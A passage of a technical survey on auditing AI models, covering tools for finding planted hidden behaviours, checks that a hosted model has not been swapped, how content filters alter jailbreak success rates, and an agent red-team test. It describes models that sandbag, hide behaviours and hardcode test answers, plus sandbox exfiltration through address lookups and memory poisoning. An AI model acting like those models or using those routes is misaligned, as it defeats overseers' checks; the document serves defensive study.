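One of the better results for a white-box tool came from tests on a model that opposed AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, which revealed features about regulation and criticism of government, it found this in eight. But activation oracles reached 14, and scaffolded prefill and scaffolded text completion reached 15 each. The researchers developed and tuned their tools on this model and 11 others, so it may be a favourable case for all the tools.

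### Why useful evidence does not always lead to an answer

Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to turn it into a correct guess. To guess correctly, the investigator had to call the tool, notice the relevant output, form the right hypothesis and test it.

The investigator never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefill, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding removed this problem by generating many varied prompts from one call.

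Other tools misled the investigator. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time following up these false admissions. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. When the investigator began by reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The effect varied by behaviour. The investigator recognised deference to users more often with Petri (41 of 64 runs, against 17 without it), but recognised concern for animal welfare less often (37 against 60).

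Even with relevant evidence, the investigator model could miss the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the investigator's questions stayed general, about puzzles and code. A person who knows the field might have made the connection, so the low scores of white-box tools partly reflect the limits of a small investigator model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators may narrow the gap.

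The design of the tools also affected the comparison. The sparse autoencoders, logit lens and activation oracles worked on a fixed set of prompts that the investigator could not change, while the scaffolded tools accepted hints and wrote new prompts. No version of the test added scaffolding to ordinary chat. Without scaffolding, text completion, user-turn sampling and prefill did no better than chat, so the scaffolded tools' gain might come largely from sending many varied prompts at once. A version with 100 ordinary chat prompts per call would show how much the unusual formats contribute.

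### Black-box tools that many hosted APIs refuse

*AuditBench* classifies its three best tools as black-box because none of them reads or changes the model's internals. Many customers of hosted models still could not use them, because all three need control over the raw prompt, including where the chat markers go. Neither current Claude models nor OpenAI's reasoning models allow prefill or raw text completion.

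On such an API, an investigator could use only chat and tools built on chat, which succeeded in about a third of the runs. An organisation that hosts the model itself could use all three tools without reading activations. A third-party host could offer the same control by accepting raw text, so the tester does not always need to hold the weights.

The term "black-box" therefore covers two quite different kinds of access, with and without control of the raw prompt, and an audit report should state which the auditors had. How much this control would help in auditing a closed hosted model is unknown. The gains of 16 to 22.5 percentage points come from altered copies of one open-weight model and include the effect of scaffolding.

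### Queries and weights in small clinical networks

Three studies from November 2026 compared auditing by query with auditing with access to the weights, on much smaller networks that make medical predictions or decisions. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to audit simulated networks through a calculator, which held the weights in some runs and only returned predictions in others. One network underestimated the risk for older women who farmed because its training records omitted deaths among them. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. The ability to compute mattered more than access to the weights. When Astra had the weights as text but no calculator, its readings became unreliable on networks of 3,457 weights. With the calculator, it could analyse networks more than ten times that size.

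Their second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), used data from a real stroke trial. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs through queries alone. It also reported many lesser problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but small. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

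Queries worked less well against a narrow trigger. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to decide which radiotherapy requests need a physicist's attention. Three of them wrongly approved requests with a missing anatomical structure if the treatment target measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Claude Opus 5.5 found the trigger in one of the three with up to 150 queries, and in a different one with the weights but no ability to run code. This result is no evidence that weight access works better.

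Random requests could easily miss the trigger. Target volumes ranged from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, and if a fifth of all requests had a missing structure, 150 random requests would have only a 31% chance of including at least one that met both trigger conditions. These networks had just eight inputs. An auditor of a language model has a far larger space to search, so success with queries on small clinical networks is weak evidence that queries can find backdoors in language models.

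### How far planted flaws stand for natural ones

Researchers plant flaws because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. The experiment by Che and colleagues is a partial exception because it tested methods that developers might really use to remove knowledge, and the flaw was that those methods did not work. The other comparisons use planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

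Planted behaviours can be too easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A tendency that developed gradually during the original training may be spread more widely. Text completion also had an advantage on models that learned from documents, because it prompts the model for the same kind of text, so its 86.6% success rate on one group partly measures how well it recovers the training material.

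They can also be too hard. Taylor's auditors could not catch the underperforming models by reading their written reasoning, because the auditors' colleagues had trained the models directly to underperform. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal that decision in its reasoning, although it might also adapt to the audit. In *AuditBench*, the models were trained not to confess, and that training included attempts to extract a confession with prefill. Prefill might work better on a model that nobody had trained to resist it.

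The auditors usually know more than they would in a real audit. Every *AuditBench* model has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure how often a tool would raise suspicion of a sound model. Taylor and colleagues did include honest models, and false alarms were the auditors' most common error. In the stroke-trial study, Astra's instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for, and the flaws were large. The only flaw it missed in all three runs was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

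*AuditBench* suggests that the choice of planting method can matter as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups and 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which group most resembles a natural fault. An auditor should therefore try a tool on several kinds of planted models, and on some models with no planted fault, before relying on it. Language models from more developers also need to be tested. Che's models, Taylor's two underperforming models and the *AuditBench* models in the main results all derive from Meta's Llama 3 family, which is well behind the leading models of 2026.

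## Checking that the model tested is the model in use

The researchers in these comparisons knew which weights they were testing. A customer of a hosted model knows only the model name in its request, and the provider can change what runs under that name during or after a test. An organisation that hosts its own model can keep the weights fixed, but they can still behave differently on another server.

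### How a hosted result goes out of date

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists obstacles that outside evaluators face when they use providers' APIs. Providers update models in the middle of an evaluation, which invalidates the earlier results. They also add new reasoning settings without warning and, when their servers are overloaded, swap in quantized or weaker models without telling customers. Evaluators have few ways to verify any of this. The list draws partly on the writers' experience and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often these things happen.

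A provider may substitute one model for another as official policy. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious hacking activity in traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expects this to affect very little traffic, but it is likely to affect a security tester's prompts. If 60 of 200 attack prompts go to GPT-5.2, the attack success rate describes a mixture of two models. A tester's harmless prompts could also go to GPT-5.2, because OpenAI says its checks apply to accounts, though it plans to move most of them to individual requests.

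Testers can use the API request logs to see which model replied and separate their results by model. They can also verify their identity and apply for "trusted access", which restores access to GPT-5.3-Codex. Their results then apply to the service that approved accounts get, which may differ from the one an ordinary attacker's account gets.

Since July 2026, the optional fallback for refused requests on Claude's API has had a default mode in which Anthropic chooses the substitute model based on the type of refusal.

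A provider can also change a model's output without changing the model itself. According to Anthropic's release notes for November 3, 2026, text from Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both released months earlier, carries a watermark that marks it as machine-written. Text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the customer changes the sampling settings, which suggests that the watermark affects the choice of tokens. The notes don't mention any effect on refusals, so a tester with older results would have to rerun some tests to check for one.

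A single changed reply is not evidence that the model has changed, because identical requests can get different replies even when nothing has changed. Sampling is the main reason, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping can change the rounding in its calculations enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hosted models factual questions that each model had already answered consistently. On a retest at temperature zero, the share of answers that differed ranged from 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash.

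Providers retire models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions such as Codex. Preview models may get only two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI set December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later.

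Hofer and colleagues found that replayed prompt injections almost never worked on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After these models' shutdown dates, nobody can repeat the experiment through the standard APIs. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a retired model, and Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to Claude Opus 4.1, which it retired in August 2026.

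### Counting one telltale reply

The simplest statistical check counts a single behaviour. Suppose a certain prompt gets a telltale reply, such as a particular opening phrase, 10% of the time from the true model and 60% of the time from a cheaper substitute. If the provider sends 15% of traffic to the substitute, the rate becomes

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% = 17.5%

The tester needs enough samples to tell 17.5% from 10%. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% (the chance of detecting a real change), the usual approximation is

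n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the true model's rate, p₁ is the rate after rerouting, and n comes to about 150. The number depends heavily on how much traffic goes to the substitute:

| Traffic sent to the substitute | Telltale rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | Fewer than 10 |
| 15% | 17.5% | About 150 |
| 5% | 12.5% | About 1,200 |

These figures assume the tester already knows the 10% rate precisely. A tester who must estimate it from an equal number of reference samples needs about 330 samples from each side to detect the 15% case.

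The calculation also assumes that the provider chooses at random which requests to reroute. If it reroutes only requests that look like hacking, a harmless telltale prompt will always reach the true model and the check will miss the rerouting. The tester would need a telltale prompt that resembles the attack prompts.

A bigger difficulty is that the tester rarely knows what the substitute is, and so can't predict which reply would reveal it. The tests researchers have developed for this problem compare many replies at once.

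### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a trusted reference. The test then measures how similar the replies are, by counting the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

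distance = S(reference, reference) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(reference, endpoint)

S is the average number of matching positions. Suppose that two replies from the reference match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two replies from the endpoint. A reply from the reference and a reply from the endpoint match at only 9 on average. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy.

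To judge whether a distance of 6 is large, the program randomly splits all the replies to each prompt into two new sets and recalculates the distance. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a model had trained just once on each of 1,000 examples. It did so even when the training examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so a tester may be able to detect fine-tuning without guessing its subject.

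Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. The test flagged eleven as different from the weights Meta had released, and false alarms alone would explain only one or two of these. Some differed more from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results. The test's power to detect quantization in a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. Distances between copies of the same model at a reputable host were also sometimes large, because different inference software produced different text.

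Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the tester wants to know. It would mislead a customer who suspects a host of swapping in a cheaper model. But it is correct for a tester who wants to apply old results to a new server, because the new server produces different text.

Agents need a different comparison because their actions may matter more than the wording of their replies. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same distance measure to an agent's choice of tools, counting two runs as similar only if the agent chose the same option in the same test scenario.

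### A rank test with one reply per prompt

A dishonest provider could notice a customer sending the same prompt ten times and give that customer the true model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and using ordinary questions from real conversations. The repetition happens on the tester's own machine:

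1. The tester sends a prompt to the endpoint once and to a local copy of the model 100 times.
2. The local copy scores all 101 replies. For each token, it looks up the token's rank among its own predictions (1 for the most likely, 2 for the next) and takes the logarithm. The score is the average over the reply.
3. The program finds where the endpoint's reply falls among the 100 local ones, as a number from 0 to 1.
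4. The tester repeats this for 100 prompts.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its replies are as likely to fall at one place as at another, so the 100 numbers should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a damaged copy that picks unlikely tokens more often, they bunch towards 1. The test measures the unevenness with

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

where n is the number of prompts, r_i is the i-th smallest of the numbers, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where that number would fall if the spread were perfectly even.

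Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power at every level of rerouting, from no traffic to all of it, and averaged the results. Average power was 39% to 64% against 4-bit copies of three small models, but only 5% to 13% against 8-bit copies, which equality testing also mostly missed. The test was far better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to jailbreak the model, with average power of 86% to 90%.

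The rank test needs the local model's token probabilities, so it works only for open-weight models, while equality testing needs only the text of the replies. Neither test requires the provider to reveal the random seed it used to pick tokens. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks in which the provider and tester share a seed.

### Fingerprints from obscure facts

A customer who buys access to a closed model through a reseller has no local copy to compare it with. Fang and colleagues designed Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) for this case. It uses the developer's official API as the reference and tests the model with questions about facts at the edge of its knowledge. Most models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary from one try to the next. Some questions between these extremes get the same answer from a model every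 time, sometimes a wrong one, while other models often answer differently.

One such question for GPT-5.4 asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which the stored answer is 126°C. The method has four steps:

1. The official model proposes facts with numerical answers, in fields such as chemistry and astronomy.
2. The program asks about each fact under varied settings and keeps the questions with stable answers, right or wrong.
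3. It asks the official model the remaining questions again, to measure how often the model disagrees with itself.
4. It puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and raises an alarm if the disagreements are too many to be the model's ordinary variation.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 224 questions remained after the second step, and about three answers (1.3%) changed on the retest. Three changes are too few to estimate the true rate precisely, so the program uses the upper 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%. An endpoint then triggers an alarm only if it produces at least 16 mismatches.

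Fang and colleagues tested KBF on every pairing of 16 hosted models in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price range. KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 retests of the true models. A later set of 28 retests in September 2026 also produced no false alarms. Checking GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in that set, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

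Partial rerouting was harder to detect. With two rounds of questions, KBF could detect it 95% of the time once it affected a large enough share of requests. That share ranged from 15% to 55% across eight pairs of models. These results come from replaying stored answers with simulated rerouting.

In a field test of six resellers, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, six of which were advertised as Claude models. On one platform, almost half of the answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the official ones. In a wider group of seven platforms that sold Opus 4.6 at two prices, KBF flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with resellers substituting other models to save money, but Fang and colleagues caution that a flag shows only an inconsistency and that finding its cause takes further evidence.

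KBF's resistance to false alarms is a disadvantage for some security tests. It flagged none of nine quantized deployments, and on the stronger models it flagged none of the ordinary system prompt changes that Fang and colleagues tried. It would therefore probably miss a hidden system prompt that weakens refusals, which the rank test detects well. Equality testing, by contrast, raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials in which Fang and colleagues gave five true models new role prompts, temperatures and background documents. These trials put equality testing at a disadvantage because it requires identical settings on both sides.

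| Check | Reference it needs | Works on closed models | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A local copy, or earlier samples from the same API | Only to detect change over time | Small changes in precision |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local copy with token probabilities | No | 8-bit quantization |
| KBF | The official API | Yes | Quantization, changed system prompts |

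### Why closed models are harder to check

With an open-weight model, the tester can build a reference that no provider controls, but every reference sample for a closed model comes from the developer's own service. Comparing a reseller's outputs with those samples can reveal that the reseller is serving a different model. If the developer changes the model, though, the reference and the reseller's outputs may change together, so the comparison may miss the change.

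The tester's only independent evidence of whether the model has changed is a set of old replies. Fang and colleagues compared models' new answers with stored ones between March and September 2026. All 16 models still matched after seven weeks. By the ninth week two had drifted, one only just past the threshold. On day 179, ten of 11 models matched their original answers, while disagreements on GLM-5 had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

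A match with old answers is weak evidence that a model's safety training is unchanged, because a developer could make the model refuse more or fewer requests without changing its answers about boiling points. A tester who cares about refusals should therefore also store replies to some of the attack prompts and apply equality testing to them. The sampling settings must be the same on both dates, which on the newest Claude models means leaving them at their defaults.

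### Fixing the weights and the server on local hardware

A tester who holds the weights can check them directly. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. The tester hashes the weight files before the test and again on the production machine. If the strings match, the files are identical. If they also match the developer's hashes, nobody altered the download, although a backdoor in the original release would pass this check.

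The organisation should also pin the inference server, which means recording its exact version and turning off automatic updates. Even with both precautions, several things outside the weight files can change the model's behaviour:

| What differs | How it happens | How it can mislead a test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | The server reads 16-bit files but stores the weights at 4 or 8 bits | The tester attacks one set of numbers and users get another |
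| Chat template | The server wraps messages in different role markers or drops the system message | A password in the system prompt never leaks because the model never received it |
| Server settings | The default temperature or reply limit differs | Rare failures become rarer, or replies end before the harmful part |
| Text handling | The server adds or removes spaces | A judge that looks for an exact string misses it |

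Quantization changes the model because it rounds every weight. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If these were evenly spaced between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.30 would become 0.33. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and the same weight would move by less than 0.004. Real methods choose the values more cleverly, but the difference in rounding error helps explain why Zhu and colleagues could often detect 4-bit copies but rarely 8-bit ones. Their tests show only that the text changed. To find out whether refusals also became weaker, a tester has to run the attack prompts on the quantized copy.

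The chat template turns a conversation into a single text, with markers to show who is speaking. It is often stored in a separate file from the weights, and the server may replace it with its own. The role markers can matter a great deal, as *AuditBench* showed with user-turn sampling. To check the template, the tester can have both servers print the exact tokens the model receives for the same conversation, then compare the two lists. The hashes should also cover the template, the tokenizer files and the command that starts the server.

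Zhu and colleagues measured how much these details matter by comparing three open models running on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor with the same models on an A100 and at commercial hosts. The percentages are the share of repeated trials in which each test found a difference.

| Model and where it ran | Rank test | Equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, own A100 | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
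| Llama-3.2-3B, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B, own A100 | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B, Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B, own A100 | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

Changing the processor made little difference, but both hosted versions of the Llama model clearly differed from the local copy. Mistral's figure was 100% only because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the figure fell to 21.1%.

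A host's label also cannot confirm that its model matches the one tested. Fang and colleagues compared four hosts of DeepSeek-V3.2 with a full-precision reference, using a more sensitive test that examined each question separately. Only Novita's version differed clearly, although its 8-bit label did not indicate a problem. A customer who tests a downloaded copy and then uses a host should therefore compare replies from both before relying on the test results.

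### When to repeat the check

The tester can scatter control prompts through the whole run, since a check made only before the test cannot detect a substitute that appears an hour later. In a run of 20,000 attack attempts, 150 control prompts add less than 1% to the number of requests, and their timestamps can show when the replies changed. This also helps with reproducibility. Brundage and colleagues note that results can differ with the timing of API calls as well as the model version.

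Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring after the test for anything that changes as quickly as an API. They also propose that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower level of assurance until someone reviews it. The field has not yet agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

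Frequent checks produce false alarms. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year, even if the model never changes. If the tester repeats each failed check with fresh samples and acts only when both fail, that chance drops to about 12%. Requiring two failures also makes real changes harder to detect. A change that a single check would detect 80% of the time triggers both checks only 64% of the time in any one week, though later weekly checks can still detect a lasting change.

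## Weaknesses in filters and serving software

A test through a hosted API measures the model together with the filters around it. A freshly installed open-weight model usually has no filters, so the same test measures the model alone. The two attack success rates are not comparable, even if the prompts, the number of tries and the judge are identical.

Hosted services also differ in which filters they apply by default. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft filters prompts and replies for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm by default, and checks prompts for jailbreaks. Its default list omits the separate filter for instructions hidden in documents, so a test of an email assistant may run without the filter most relevant to it. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the adjustable filters on the Gemini API are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, while a few protections, such as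 those against child-safety harms, are always on.

### How filters change the success rate

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attack attempts to a hosted model. The input filter lets 20% of them through, the model complies with 50% of those, and the output filter passes 40% of the resulting replies:

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 40

The attack success rate is 4%. If passing the input filter were unrelated to whether the model complies, the same attempts would succeed 50% of the time on the model without filters.

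The tester cannot check that assumption from the results, because the model never received the 800 blocked attempts. If c is the share of them that the model would have complied with, the bare model's success rate is

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × c

The rate is 18% if c is 10% and 58% if c is 60%. The hosted test alone can only narrow the rate to between 10% and 90%.

An attack's chance of passing the filter could be positively or negatively correlated with its chance of working on the model. A prompt that looks harmless to the filter may also look harmless to the model. The model would then comply more often with the attempts that get through than with the rest, and the bare rate would be below 50%. But some attacks that avoid detection work less well on the model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off for some of the more advanced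 attacks tested. In that case, the bare rate could be above 50%.

The same problem affects estimates of how much several filters catch together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule that the layers' miss rates multiply if the layers fail independently. Xin and colleagues' results show that this rule can greatly underestimate what gets through. They ran an automated attack called PAIR against Mistral-7B and applied each filter to both the prompts and the replies. Llama Guard, Meta's open filter model, flagged 87% of the prompts and 76% of the replies. If the misses were independent, about 3% (13% × 24%) would have passed both checks, but 9% did. For OpenAI's moderation service, the predicted rate was 6% and the actual rate was 18%.

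*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports similar results from an earlier experiment with seven layers of defence around one open-weight model. The layers' failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. Nearly all the correlation disappeared when they compared only prompts of similar difficulty, which suggests that some prompts are hard for every layer.

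Multiplying two filters' miss rates can underestimate how many attacks get past both. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of easy attacks and 70% of hard ones, their misses are independent within each group, and half the attacks are hard. Each filter misses 40% overall, and multiplying these rates gives 16%. But 1% of easy attacks and 49% of hard ones get past both filters, which averages to 25%. A tester should therefore run the attacks through the complete system instead of multiplying rates from separate tests.

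Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreak they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier tests on models without filters may have overstated the practical danger. The warning is reasonable, but an organisation has to choose its filter before an attack comes. In the PAIR test on Mistral-7B, between none and 53% of attempts got past, depending on the filter. The researchers also used published attacks designed mainly to defeat models, and an attacker who takes the filter into account may do better.

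A filter can also score well by blocking too much. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how often a stack of seven defences refused harmless prompts. When the defences ran separately, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. When they ran together, they refused 83%, because the layers affected one another. A test of a filtered system therefore needs harmless prompts on the same topics as the attacks. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

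### What refusal codes reveal

A hosted API often returns a code that shows whether a filter acted. The codes differ between providers, and some are ambiguous.

| Service | What the tester receives | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Error 400 with the code "content_filter" | The filter blocked the prompt |
| Azure OpenAI | Normal response with the finish reason "content_filter" | The filter blocked some or all of the reply |
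| Azure OpenAI | Normal response with an error in the filter results | The filter did not run |
| Gemini API | Error 400 with "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist" | A filter blocked the prompt |
| Gemini API | Error 400 with "safety" | A filter blocked the prompt or the reply |
| Claude API | Normal response with the stop reason "refusal" | A safety classifier declined |
| Claude API | Text declining the request, with the stop reason "end_turn" | Probably the model's own refusal |
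| OpenAI API | Error "cyber_policy" | OpenAI has suspended access or, for some customers, blocked one request |
| OpenAI API | Error "identifier blocked" | OpenAI has blocked one end user |

Azure's codes separate the layers most clearly. They also reveal a weakness. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that requests go through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow. An attack that succeeds this way would count against the whole system, although the filter never processed it. The tester should look for the error in the filter results and report such attempts separately, but still as real failures, because users are exposed to the same gap.

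Google's products report blocks in different ways. The Gemini API returns an error for a blocked prompt. On Google's enterprise platform, a separate response field gives the reason for the block, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. A testing tool built for one format may misread the other.

Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "refusal" as the code that safety classifiers return on Claude's API, and "end_turn" as the code for a reply that finished naturally. A refusal that the model writes itself is an ordinary reply, so it should carry "end_turn", though Anthropic does not say this explicitly. AWS shows the same refusal code for Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, so customers there can also tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

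A classifier's refusal also includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", which can help testers spot a mistake in the test. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a category for requests that the model write its internal reasoning into its answer. Some test prompts ask for this because it helps the judge, and a tester who doesn't read the category could mistake the resulting refusal for resistance to the attack.

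If a refusal arrives before any output, the prompt probably triggered the classifier. If it arrives partway through, the reply probably did. Anthropic tells customers to discard partial output in the second case, but a tester should keep it because it shows how much harmful text reached the user before the classifier stopped the reply.

If the optional fallback to another Claude model is enabled, one refusal can cause the API to send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. These turns lack the marker that normally shows a change of model, so the tester has to check the model name in every response.

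OpenAI's error codes can reflect the account's status rather than the content of the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious hacking activity above a threshold can lead to a temporary suspension, during which requests return "cyber_policy". If the organisation does not label its end users, the suspension can cover the whole organisation. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the same code can also mean that a classifier blocked a single request, even in the middle of a reply. OpenAI blocks individual user labels in a similar way and says it cannot currently unblock them. If a harmless control prompt also fails, the account has lost access and the later attacks never reached the model.

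### Open-weight models under repeated attack

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, which sells AI security products of the kind the study recommends buying. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also held conversations, usually five to ten turns long, in which an attacker model adapted to the target's replies. The conversations combined 96 harmful goals with five strategies.

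On average, single-prompt attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time and attacks over a conversation 64.21%. Cisco presents the difference as evidence that models fail to maintain their safeguards over a long exchange, but a conversation also gives the attacker more tries. The last column shows how often at least one of seven independent prompts would succeed at each model's single-prompt rate.

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | Seven independent prompts |
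|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 37% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.4% | 39.7% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 69% |

For DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-OSS, the extra tries could account for most of the increase. Qwen's result is 25 points higher than calculated, so the conversation itself probably helped the attacker there. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different goals and real tries are not independent.

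Cisco attributes Gemma's low conversation rate to Google's emphasis on safety, but the model's size may also explain it. Gemma-3-1B is by far the smallest of the eight, and a model with one billion parameters may lose track of a long conversation or fail to produce anything useful to the attacker.

The scoring adds more uncertainty because the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in March 2023, both to write the adaptive attacks and to judge whether they had worked. They warn of false positives and false negatives. They also say they did not know what guardrails, if any, the targets had, and they reached some models through APIs, so the results may not describe bare models.

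In a follow-up on OpenAI's open-weight models, Cisco did state that it tested without filters or other protections. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse, with rates of 14.17% for single prompts and 79.59% for conversations, about twice the earlier figures. Cisco doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to a hidden filter in the first test, new attack prompts or other settings. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 7.24% and 61.22%.

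### An agent with three levels of protection

Cisco's follow-up tested models without the software that normally surrounds them. In May 2026, Red Hat Developer published an experiment that instead tested the surrounding software, after removing the model's refusals. Red Hat sells the platform used in the test.

The target was OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and edit files. Its model was a version of Qwen3.5 from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse, so any attack that failed had to fail for another reason. The tester sent 91 prompts at each of three levels:

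1. The agent ran without added controls. Its commands executed in the same container that held 22 sensitive settings, including access tokens and API keys.
2. Commands ran in a separate container, or sandbox, without those credentials, and a network rule blocked almost all outgoing connections.
3. A classifier also screened each prompt for signs of injection before it reached the model.

| Type of attack | No controls | Sandbox and network rule | Classifier added |
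|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Taking over the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoded instructions | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Corrupting the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

These percentages are based on few attempts. The 91 prompts covered 15 probes, or about six prompts per probe. Three probes tested for credential theft, and even if all of their roughly 18 prompts failed, the true success rate could be as high as 15%. The apparent increases in the last two rows could come from one or two extra successes.

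How the sandbox works is better evidence than the percentages. It did not contain the credentials, so commands running there could not read them, regardless of the prompt. Red Hat credits the classifier with stopping encoded instructions, but most of that drop, from 56% to 11%, came with the sandbox.

A manual check found a leak that the scores did not show. The network rule still allowed the sandbox to look up internet addresses through any server, and the tester sent a file's contents out inside those lookups. Allowing only the address of the cluster's own lookup service did not work, because the platform translates that address before applying the rule, but identifying the service by its label did. An organisation should therefore try to send harmless marker data out of its own sandbox, as well as running attack prompts.

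None of the controls reliably stopped attacks on the agent's memory. Writing notes for later sessions is part of the agent's job, so a malicious note resembles an ordinary one, which makes it hard for the sandbox, the network rule and the classifier to catch. Red Hat cites research in which detectors that examined each memory entry on its own missed 66% of the poisoned ones. A method that compared conclusions drawn from several memories cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2%, but it is at an early stage.

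### Measuring a provider's servers from outside

A customer of a hosted model cannot scan the provider's inference servers or read their configuration, but some faults still affect what the customer receives. The best-known example is response time.

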